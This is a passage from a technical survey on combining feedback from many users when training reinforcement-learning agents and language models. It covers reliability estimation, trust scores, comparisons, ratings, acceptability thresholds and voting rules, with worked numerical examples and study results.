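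The researchers also plotted the average size of the feedback, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. This fell too, both overall and for Users M and S. It would have stayed level if people had merely switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it. The two curves don't show whether a user was satisfied or bored, because both kinds of user give less feedback.

A later experiment shows more directly that good behaviour can reduce feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes how Knox and colleagues made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers gave more feedback in response, but the agent performed worse. A designer who judged Cobot by the amount of feedback it received could therefore reward bad behaviour.

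Falling feedback is a particular problem for a learner that pools everyone's rewards. As satisfied users give less feedback, dissatisfied users supply a growing share of the new data, and the agent may drift away from behaviour that most people liked. Cobot's separate learners offer some protection, because they keep each user's policy and reuse it when that user returns. However, they would also keep an outdated policy for a user whose tastes had changed but who had stopped giving feedback.

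### Limits of the experiment

The experiment had no control condition, such as a version of Cobot that acted at random or one that trained a single learner on everyone's feedback, so the results don't show that separate learners worked better than the alternatives. The shift in behaviour when User M arrived is weak evidence for the method, since mixing in User M's policy at that moment would change Cobot's behaviour whether or not anybody liked the result.

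Isbell, Shelton and colleagues write in *Cobot* that it is "virtually impossible to replicate" experiments in a worldwide community of this kind. Similar field tests are uncommon. Two decades later, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2020) reported in *It Takes a Village* on a three-week trial of a chatbot in an online gaming community, and observed that most chatbot research still focused on one-to-one conversations.

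The biggest gap is that Cobot's designers checked how well its policies matched individual users but did not measure whether the people in the room were satisfied with the mixture. Users M and O would have made a good test, since one wanted roll calls almost all the time and the other disliked repeated ones. The reports don't describe what happened when both were present, or whether either found the compromise acceptable.

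Cobot's popularity can't fill this gap, because it was already popular before it started learning, and its statistics and conversation stayed available throughout. Opinions were also divided. Isbell and colleagues wrote in 2006 that some users complained about the extra chatter and others felt that Cobot had changed how people interacted in the Living Room. A user who found Cobot annoying but never rewarded or punished it had no effect on what it learned. However, a separate command let any user stop Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, so one person could overrule everyone else's preferences.

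## Weighting users by estimated reliability

Shelton's algorithm gives all users equal control, which makes sense when they want different things but makes less sense when a question has a right answer and some users are more likely to know it. If four people judge whether a robot's last move brought it closer to the exit, the agent should give the most weight to whoever judges such moves best. Usually nobody can tell the agent who that is, so it has to estimate each user's reliability from the same feedback it is combining.

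### Estimating answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, tackled this problem for medical records. Doctors who take the same patient's history may record different answers, and the true answer is often unavailable. Their method can start from a guess, such as the majority answer to each question, and then alternates between two steps.

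1. Given the current answers, it estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake.
2. Given these error rates, it recalculates how probable each possible answer is.

It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

The method can work without an answer key because accurate people agree with each other more often than inaccurate people do. Suppose three users label moves right or wrong, with accuracies c₁, c₂ and c₃, and make their errors independently. The first two agree with probability a₁₂ = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), which is the same as

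2a₁₂ − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1).

Suppose the first and second users agree on 74% of moves, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Doubling each proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then (2c₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so the first user is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second user and 60% for the third.

But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the first user right only 10% of the time, and the others 20% and 40%. These accuracies would produce the same agreement rates, so the method needs an extra assumption to choose between the two solutions, usually that most users are right more often than not.

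Dawid and Skene's full model gives each user a separate error rate for each true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, illustrate it with an item with two possible labels. Label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. Given the annotators' error rates, these three choices have a probability of 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 if label 1 is correct, and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 if label 2 is. Multiplying these probabilities by the labels' overall rates, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.00975 and 0.0768, so label 2 has an 89% chance of being correct, although the majority chose label 1.

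The same arithmetic cancels the labels of someone who answers without looking. If an annotator picks label 1 for 90% of items regardless of the correct label, each of their answers multiplies the probabilities of both labels by the same number and has no effect on the result.

### Turning labels into odds

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, brought this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning. In their algorithm, Advise, a user labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and the software treats the labels as evidence about which action is best instead of converting them into rewards. The user's consistency C is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the odds that the action is right are

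(C / (1 − C))^Δ.

This assumes even odds before any feedback arrives.

| Consistency C | One "right" multiplies the odds by | One "wrong" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1/1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 4 |

With several users, the agent multiplies their odds if their errors are independent. Suppose one user with C = 0.9 calls an action right and three users with C = 0.6 call it wrong. The odds that the action is right are 9 / 1.5³, or about 2.67, which gives it a 73% chance of being right even though most of the users call it wrong. Six users with C = 0.6 would be needed to outweigh the one with C = 0.9.

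The formula also treats repeated labels from one user as independent. If a user with C = 0.6 labels an action right six times and never labels it wrong, the odds that the action is right rise to 11.4 to 1. That is reasonable if the user sometimes presses the wrong button, but if the user has misunderstood the task, repetition only makes the agent more certain of the mistake. Griffith and colleagues assume that the user knows the right answer and that noise only affects how that answer reaches the agent.

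The agent also learns from the task's rewards. For each action, it multiplies the probability that the action is best given the user's feedback by the probability that it is best given the agent's own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Feedback from a user with C close to 0.5 therefore leaves the agent's own estimates almost unchanged.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated user on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When feedback was constant and always correct, Advise learned faster in both games than three methods that turn labels into rewards. When the simulated user labelled half of all actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man.

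They also gave Advise a wrong value for C. With a true value of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but they warned that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is scarce. They left estimating C during training to later work.

### Checking users against the agent's experience

In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez extended Advise to several trainers and estimated each one's consistency with the EM algorithm. The agent combines its own experience of the game with a trainer's labels to get P, the probability that an action is the best one. It then estimates the trainer's consistency as the expected share of correct labels,

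C = [P × (number of "right" labels) + (1 − P) × (number of "wrong" labels)] / (number of labels),

and uses the new C to update P. After repeating this several times, it averages the estimates for different actions and situations into a single C for that trainer.

Suppose a trainer calls an action right four times and wrong once. If P is 0.9, the trainer's estimated reliability is (3.6 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. If P is 0.1, the same labels give 0.26. The estimate therefore depends on the agent's existing beliefs, which come partly from the game's score.

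Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers in Pac-Man, with consistency (C) spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled about a fifth of the agent's actions. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games each, the estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight trainers. The agent also learned faster than one without feedback or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. In separate tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to do the opposite of the trainer's advice.

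Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extended the method in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their software estimates a range of plausible values for each trainer's consistency instead of a single number, which should reduce errors when feedback is scarce. It also requests feedback on the actions with the greatest uncertainty. They tested it on several games and a type 1 diabetes simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses. The feedback came from four simulated trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

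| Simulated patient | Time in healthy glucose range, no feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. The diabetes test didn't include an agent that received feedback but trusted all trainers equally, so it doesn't show how much the reliability estimates helped. In a separate Pac-Man test, agents that estimated C did well whatever its true value, while agents that assumed it was 0.8 did badly when that was wrong. Erskine and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people.

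An agent can also choose whom to ask, and the most reliable user is not always the best choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that comparisons from less rational teachers are often more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model, a nearly perfect teacher almost always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or far better. A less consistent teacher makes more mistakes when the options are close, so how often they err shows how large the gap is.

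### Checking users against each other

When people supply all the rewards, the agent has no game score against which to check them. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, instead compare each trainer with the group. Trainers say whether an action is good or bad, and the software gives each of them a trust score,

trust = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2),

where α measures how much the trainer has agreed with the group's verdicts and β how much the trainer has disagreed. Everybody starts at 0.5. At first, the verdict comes from a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to the trainer's trust. As evidence builds up, the software relies more on multiplying odds.

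After each verdict, the software adds the winning margin to α for trainers on the winning side and to β for the others. Suppose four new trainers split three to one on their first vote. The majority's answer gets a probability of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25, so the margin is 0.5. Trust in each of the three rises to 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and trust in the fourth falls to 1 / 2.5 = 0.4.

Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. They simulated 50 trainers answering 1,000 yes/no questions, with each trainer responding to about one question in ten. They varied the trainers' average accuracy from 51% to 100% and how much accuracy differed between trainers, and ran each combination 100 times. Their method was the most accurate in almost every case, though the difference from other methods was statistically significant in only 487 of 900 comparisons. Simple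 voting did slightly better when all trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time. In that case there are no differences in reliability to find, so the trust scores only add errors.

They also trained an agent to cross a grid of 100 squares using rewards from five simulated trainers. When the agent repeated an action in the same situation, the software sometimes requested feedback on it again, more often if the trainers' earlier verdict had been close. With trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent scored about 90% for closeness to the best policy, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. Requesting feedback after every action took about ten times as many requests and did not produce better policies.

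Both kinds of test used labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the same idea to comparisons, by adding a trust value tᵤ for each user u to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(user u picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−tᵤ(R(x) − R(y)))).

A user with trust value t = 1 follows the shared reward R, a user with t = 0 answers at random, and a user with t = −1 tends to pick the worse option. The software estimates R and all the trust values together. Users don't need to judge the same pairs, because their answers all help to fit the same reward model.

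Reversing the signs of R and every t leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as in the example with three users. The software chooses between the two solutions by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything, so the larger group of users determines the direction of the first update. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable users and one who preferred the opposite of the true reward, it always found the true reward. With one reliable user and three opposed ones, it learned the reverse every time and treated the reliable user as the adversary.

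### When a minority looks unreliable

All of these methods assume that there is one right answer. Guo and colleagues point out that some other methods look for a consensus that fits the majority's preferences, which cannot be right or wrong. If users have different tastes, the software can still calculate a reliability score for each user, but the score measures how often that user agrees with the majority or with the task's own reward.

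Suppose the four trainers in the earlier example share a television, and three like sport while the fourth prefers drama. After a second evening on which three approve of sport and one objects, Guo and colleagues' formulas give each sport fan a trust value of 0.68 and the drama fan 0.32, even though none of them has made a mistake.

If a user's score is below 0.5, an agent that multiplies odds treats their feedback as evidence for the opposite. Suppose the agent eventually estimates C = 0.9 for each of the three sport fans and 0.1 for the drama fan. The odds that sport is right are then 9³ = 729 if the drama fan says nothing, but 9⁴ = 6,561 if the drama fan objects. The drama fan would do better to say nothing, or even to praise the sport.

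The damage can spread to questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose this user disagrees with the others about programmes, which make up 80% of the decisions, but agrees with them about everything else. A single reliability estimate for this user would then be about 0.2. If the user complains that the agent turned the volume up at midnight, the complaint would raise the odds that turning it up was right by a factor of 4.

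In the simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, the "adversarial" users give the same answers as users with opposite tastes would, so the comparisons alone can't show which they are. As with negative slopes in joint calibration, ruling out values of C below 0.5, or of t below 0, would only make the agent ignore such a user instead of doing the opposite of what they ask.

Researchers now use reliability estimates to train language models, for tasks in which the right answer is often less clear than in Pac-Man. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a version of Dawid and Skene's model to annotators' choices between responses. The paper notes that annotators disagree especially on controversial or subjective topics, but it still assumes that every comparison has a single true preference, as standard language-model training does.

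*RE-PO* (2025) also estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to those who consistently disagree with the preferences the model is learning. On the MultiPref dataset, most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a smaller group scored much lower, even when the initial assumption was that annotators were 99% reliable on average. *RE-PO* takes this as evidence that the method identifies noisy annotators, but annotators with different tastes could also receive low scores.

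*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and notes that a common model summarizes these differences in one number per annotator. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that traditional quality checks don't work for preference data, because annotators differ and no sample has a known correct label.

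### Telling error from taste

Asking users the same question twice helps to separate error from taste, because it gives an estimate of how often they slip. A user who repeats 82% of their answers slips about 10% of the time if the slips are independent, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If this user also disagrees with the group's answers on 40% of questions, slips alone would explain only 10%. Let d be the share of questions on which the user's own view differs from the group's. Then 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.4, so d is 37.5%. The calculation assumes that users don't remember their first answers, since those who do will look more consistent than they are. It also can't detect a stable misunderstanding, because someone who has confused the two buttons will give the same wrong answer each time.

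Another check is whether the same users disagree with the majority on the same questions. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that users' errors are independent given the true answer. If two users each disagree with the majority on 30 of 100 yes/no questions, independent errors would lead both to disagree on about 9 of the same questions. If they both disagree on 25, something other than chance connects their answers. It could be a shared taste, which some models of raters allow for by including several viewpoints. Hosseini and colleagues note that *Crowd-PrefRL* can also identify minority viewpoints.

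However, shared errors can look like a shared taste. In a project Passonneau and Carpenter describe, several annotators missed the same names in a text because those names were hard to spot. This check also can't help a user whose taste nobody else in the group shares.

Questions with known answers can sometimes help distinguish carelessness from differing taste. If a user does well on factual questions but often disagrees with other users about tone or style, taste is a more likely explanation than carelessness. The software would have to estimate reliability separately for each kind of question, because a single average would hide this difference. Yamagata and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, with separate estimates for groups of situations, but their aim is to detect trainers who become unreliable only in some situations.

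An estimate far below 0.5 should raise doubts about the model. Careless users end up near 0.5, so a C of 0.1 would require someone who knows the right answer and gives the wrong one nine times out of ten. Passonneau and Carpenter found no evidence of such behaviour in any dataset they had collected. A different taste, a misread instruction or a software fault may often be a more likely explanation. Yamagata and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the system investigate low scores, and change the agent's reward function if it turns out to be the problem.

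## Whether comparisons and yes/no requirements remove the need for normalisation

Many of the difficulties so far come from asking users to rate behaviour with numbers. A designer could instead ask them to pick the better of two results, sort results into classes such as "bad" and "good", or state what they find acceptable. This avoids having to decide how many of Ana's points equal one of Cho's stars, but users also differ in how they answer these questions, and the agent still has to weigh one person's answers against another's.

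| Form of feedback | Changes to a user's scale that it cancels | What still varies between users | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, using only the order | Any change that keeps the order | Nothing about scale | How much better an option is, and whether it is any good |
| Comparisons, with fitted scores | Offset | How consistently each user chooses | Whether an option is any good |
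| Ordered classes | Any change that keeps every option in its class | Where each user draws the boundaries | Differences within a class |
| Yes/no requirements | Any change that keeps every option on the same side of the threshold | How demanding each user is | Differences on the same side of the threshold |

### Comparisons

If the agent counts each user's preference between two actions as one vote, C beats both A and B by two votes to one, and Ana's large numbers have no effect.

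An agent that learns from comparisons, like one that learns from ranks, doesn't know how strongly each user prefers one option to another, or whether the user dislikes both. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a user who sees two poor results can only say which is less bad, so the agent doesn't learn how far it is from what the user wants.

Many systems try to recover the strength of preferences by fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows why this can work. Noisy comparisons that follow the model's formula reveal how large the differences between options are as well as their order, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only the order.

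But some people make more errors than others for reasons unrelated to the options. In fitted scores, a user's consistency therefore acts as the slope, much like the trust value in Hosseini and colleagues' formula. Suppose Ana picks A over C in 99% of comparisons, while Ben and Cho each pick C over A in 80%. Fitting each user separately gives a gap between A and C of 4.6 for Ana and 1.4 for each of the other two. An agent that adds these scores ranks A above C because Ana chooses more consistently.

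If Ana always picked A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The designer would have to limit the size of the scores, and that limit would determine Ana's influence. Rescaling each user's fitted scores to a common range would avoid this, but it would bring back the normalisation formulas that comparisons were meant to replace.

Comparisons between lotteries can measure intensity without relying on errors. Ana's ratings imply that she would be indifferent between B and a lottery with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of C. Ben's imply that he would be indifferent between B and a lottery with a 55% chance of C and a 45% chance of A. These answers place B at 0.95 on Ana's range and 0.55 on Ben's, as range scaling did. They still don't show whether Ana's whole range matters as much as Ben's.

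### Ordered classes

In rating-based reinforcement learning, the method that White and colleagues developed, a user watches one short clip at a time and puts it in a class. The software predicts a return for every clip and rescales the predictions to run from 0 to 1. If class i runs from boundary bᵢ to boundary bᵢ₊₁ on this scale, the probability that the user puts a clip with predicted return R in that class is proportional to

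exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)).

A larger k means that the user sorts clips more reliably. With only two classes, "bad" and "good", and a single boundary b between them, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second option, so calling a clip good is like preferring it to an imaginary clip that is only just good enough for that user.

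The software chooses the boundaries so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the user did. If a user calls 70 of 100 clips bad, the boundary falls halfway between the 70th and 71st lowest predicted returns. A more lenient user, who ranks the clips in the same order but calls only 40 of them bad, gets a lower boundary.

Separate boundaries can thus correct for strictness. If the software pooled both users' ratings and fitted one boundary, 30 clips would carry contradictory labels, and the software might wrongly treat these as noise or disagreement. White and colleagues trained a separate agent for each participant, so their experiments didn't test training one agent on several people's ratings.

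Strictness also affects how much a user's ratings reveal. If someone calls every clip bad, their ratings don't show which clips are better. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) moved the boundaries between simulated raters' rating classes to imitate people with different criteria. The performance of agents learning to make a simulated cheetah run depended on where the boundaries lay, and the best boundaries changed with the number of classes. The researchers describe the work as still in progress, and the boundary test used five runs per setting.

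White and colleagues also tested class ratings against comparisons in a study of 20 people, who used each method for 30 minutes to train one of three simulated robots. With two classes, participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found ratings less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally.

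More classes preserve more information but are harder to use consistently. When one of the researchers rated the cheetah's clips with different numbers of classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that the training method treats classes as unrelated labels, so mistaking "very good" for "good" counts as much as mistaking it for "very bad". This objection seems overstated, because the class boundaries are ordered and the correct class gets a lower probability the further the prediction is from it. Class ratings remain in use, for example in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026).

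### Requirements that everyone can meet

A qualitative requirement is a condition that behaviour either meets or doesn't. Suppose Ana and Ben accept any action they rate at least 0, and Cho accepts anything with an average of at least four stars.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Ben | Not acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Cho | Not acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

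Only B is acceptable to all three. The agent can choose it without knowing how Ana's points compare with Cho's stars, and Ana can't change the result by multiplying her ratings by 1,000. When exactly one option meets everyone's requirements, the agent needs no common scale.

The result depends heavily on the thresholds, though. If Ana also found C acceptable, both B and C would meet everyone's requirements. She prefers B, while Ben and Cho prefer C, so the agent would need another rule to choose between them. Votes would select C and range scaling would select B, as before, but the choice would matter less because everyone would find either option acceptable.

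If instead Ben required a rating of at least 0.5, no action would suit everyone. B would fail for Ben, C for Ana, and A for both Ben and Cho. Counting dissatisfied users rules out A but leaves B and C tied. Someone must then decide whether to relax Ben's requirement or Ana's. Ben's shortfall under B (0.4) and Ana's under C (100) can't be compared directly because they are on different scales.

The designer must also decide whether requirements apply to every action or only on average. If averages are enough, a policy that takes C 40% of the time and B otherwise gives Ana an average of 14, which is above her threshold, and Ben and Cho like it better than always taking B. Many policies then meet everyone's requirements. Averaging also lets Ana's 90 points from B offset most of a 100-point loss from C, so the sizes of her ratings matter again.

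### Requirements stated as frequencies

A household might require the agent to do something acceptable to each person in at least 95% of cases. Acceptance rates are in the same unit for every user, so the agent can use them to balance the users when it can't satisfy them all, for example by making the lowest rate as high as possible.

A count of failures ignores how serious they are. An agent could have a 95% success rate for each of two users, even if its failures for one are recording the wrong programme and its failures for the other are switching off the heating in winter.

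Frequencies also favour demanding users. Suppose Dee prefers drama but accepts sport on 50 of 100 evenings, while Eli accepts only sport. An agent that maximises the lower acceptance rate shows sport on the 50 evenings when Dee accepts it and splits the other 50 equally between drama and sport. Both then accept the programme on 75 evenings, but Dee gets drama on only 25. If she never accepted sport, she would get drama on 50. The rule therefore penalises her for being tolerant and gives her a reason to claim that she never accepts sport.

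### Users who accept more than one answer

Yes/no judgments can show that a user is happy with several options, which comparisons hide. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. People asked when the country became independent might accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only one winning answer discards the other.

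In the study, 20 Malaysians judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts, many about culture, religion or language. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three, including all or none.

In 70% of these judgments, the person accepted more than one response. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three people. An aggregation rule that picks the most widely accepted response for each prompt would have discarded the others.

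| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the rule picks it as the winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts where at least two people accept it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

Response A looks dominant when we count only wins, although B received more acceptances overall. Tie-breaking may explain some of A's lead, because the highest-rated responses tied on 44 prompts.

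The 79% figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore doesn't show that participants agreed on which responses were good. Their written reasons provide some evidence of such agreement. In one example, people valued a discarded response about solidarity with Gaza at work for balancing moral principle with career obligations.

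Chua and colleagues argue that forcing users to pick one answer may create the agreement it appears to measure, because the data will always contain a winner. They didn't run a forced-choice version to test this, but the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry model supports the concern. If every user accepts both x and y but 60% pick x when they have to choose, the model fits the same score gap as it would if the other 40% found x unacceptable.

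### Ranking policies by how many others they beat

Alamdari and colleagues replace a policy's rank with the share of possible policies that a user likes less than that policy. This share gives users a common unit that doesn't depend on anyone's threshold. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, where a policy's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

The example with Ana, Ben and Cho has only one situation, so a policy consists of three probabilities and the solid is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always take A, B or C. Ana prefers always taking B to 95% of the policies in the triangle, and Ben and Cho each prefer it to 55% of them.

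Alamdari and colleagues use these shares to build versions of several established voting and fairness rules. The rules give different results when applied to the three users.

| Rule | What it looks for | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | The highest sum of the users' shares | Always B |
| Maximum quantile | The highest share for whoever has the lowest | B 85% of the time, C 15% |
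| 90% approval | The most users with a share of at least 90% | C at least 53% of the time |
| Plurality | The most users who get their favourite policy | Always C |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group has enough veto power to block | C between 14% and 41% of the time, otherwise B |

In the veto core, a group with x% of the users can veto x% of the policies. The group blocks a policy if all its members prefer more than (100 − x)% of the possible policies to that one. Ben and Cho make up two-thirds of the users, and both prefer 45% of the possible policies to always taking B. Since 45% is more than one-third, they can block that policy. On her own, Ana can block any policy that takes C more than about 41% of the time.

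Under the maximum-quantile rule, each of the three users prefers the result to about 68% of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of users, there is a policy that every user prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies. The solid's centre of gravity is always such a policy. In the example, it chooses each action a third of the time, and all three users prefer it to at least 44% of policies. But the centre doesn't depend on users' preferences, so the software searches for the policy that every user prefers to the largest possible share of policies.

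The software can find maximum-quantile and veto-core policies efficiently if it can estimate volumes. Plurality is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time, and even a good approximation is hard to find. Approval voting is also NP-hard when the required share is above 7/8. It is not yet known how hard the Borda count is. In practice, all the rules took less than ten minutes on problems with 243 situations and up to ten users, once the software had sampled the policies.

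In these tests, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. Simulated users cared about different warehouses and gave penalties on different scales. The researchers estimated each user's shares from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten versions of the problem. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all users do equally well. They also calculated the geometric mean of returns, which is low if any user does very badly.

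| Rule | Gini index, 5 users | Geometric mean, 5 users | Gini index, 10 users | Geometric mean, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of raw returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest raw return for the worst-off user | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

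The rules based on shares treated users more equally than those based on raw returns, as one would expect when users have different scales. But the experiment didn't include a sum of range-scaled returns, so it doesn't show that shares work better than ordinary normalisation. Both measures of success also use range-scaled returns, so the researchers still had to normalise the users' rewards to judge whether they did equally well.

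Shares are much like normalisation in other ways. With one situation and three actions, the share of policies that a user likes less than always taking the middle action equals that action's range-scaled value, so the figures are again 95% and 55%. With more actions, the share and the scaled value can differ, and shares then depend on how the designer lists the actions. If the list contains C twice, the share of policies that Ben and Cho like less than always taking B falls from 55% to 30%, even though the duplicate adds no new option. The total for always taking B drops from 2.05 to 1.60, below the total of 2 for always taking C.

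The method removes the need to compare Ana's scale with Ben's. But because policies can be random, it needs more than each user's ranking of actions. The differences between a user's own scores must also be meaningful.

### When inaccurate scores are better than rankings

Switching to rankings makes sense if a user's scores contain nothing useful beyond their order. Wang and Shah show in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can contain more useful information than their order, even when nobody knows how each person distorts the scale.

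Suppose a coin toss decides which of two papers each of two reviewers scores. Neither reviewer has seen both papers, so rankings contain no information about which is better, and one can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Always choosing the paper with the higher score is no better in the worst case, because one reviewer may be so lenient that their score is always higher. The rule then picks whichever paper that reviewer got.

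Wang and Shah's solution is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more when the gap d between the scores is larger. One version picks the paper with the higher score with probability

½ + ½ × d / (1 + d).

Suppose the papers' true values are 0.2 and 0.8, one reviewer reports these values correctly, and the other adds 1.

| Paper that the lenient reviewer gets | Scores for the worse and better paper | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
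|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.6 | 81% |
| The worse one | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 36% |

The average is 58%. The method works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better paper. Wang and Shah prove that the chance is always above 50%, whatever the two distortions are, as long as each reviewer would score the better paper higher than the worse one. They extend the result to ranking many papers when each reviewer scores two of them and every true ranking is equally likely beforehand. Using the scores then always gives a better chance of finding the whole ranking than using only each reviewer's order.

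This result has several limits for an agent with many users. The reviewers must agree on which paper is better, so it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who disagree. The assignment must be random. The choice between the papers must also be random, because no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

When scores are accurate, the method does worse than always choosing the higher score. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, it made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, while always choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer always added 1 to their scores, the method made 9% fewer errors than guessing, and always choosing the higher score was no better than guessing.

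Wang and Shah therefore don't show that raw scores are safe to add. They also quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally harmful. They accept that rankings may be better for quick online tasks, where comparisons are often easier to give and people's scores can contradict their own rankings.

### Asking how much better

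A designer can also ask users to compare two options and say how strongly they prefer one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred language models trained with this kind of information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had users compare two robot movements with a slider. The middle means that the user likes both equally, and the ends, at −1 and 1, mean a strong preference for one.

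Studies with 18 and 14 people tested the slider on a robot that served drinks, comparing it with a simpler choice of one movement, the other, or "about equal". After ten answers, models trained on slider positions predicted a user's further slider answers better than models trained on choices. However, users were similarly satisfied with the movements the robot learned from each kind of feedback. They found the simpler choice slightly easier and didn't rate the slider as significantly more expressive.

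The slider's advantage was clearer in simulations of a driving task. After 20 well-chosen questions, the similarity between the learned and true preferences (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with simple choices. The resulting behaviour earned 100% of the best possible reward with the slider and 97% with simple choices.

These experiments trained the robot for one person at a time. With several people, slider positions raise the question of scale again. Wilde and colleagues model a user's position as

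slider = (R(x) − R(y)) / (α × G),

where G is the largest difference in reward between any two options for that user. The user moves the slider all the way to one end once a difference reaches a share α of G, so positions never go beyond −1 or 1. If everyone has an α of 1, Ana moves the slider 0.95 towards B when comparing it with C, while Ben and Cho each move it 0.45 towards C. B wins by 0.05, the same narrow margin as under range scaling.

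If Ben's α is 0.5, he moves the slider twice as far, to 0.9, and C wins by 0.4. Wilde and colleagues' software estimates α from a user's answers, so it could correct for Ben's habit. But it would still measure each user's preferences against that user's own largest difference.

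## What happens to disagreement when comparisons are pooled

Developers of language models usually pool many people's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them, treating conflicting answers as noise. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the reward of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain all the comparisons together. If users want different things, fitting this model amounts to holding a vote under a rule the developer never chose.

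### Why the fitted scores follow Borda scores

In the simplest case, the hidden voting rule is the Borda count. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly chosen option.

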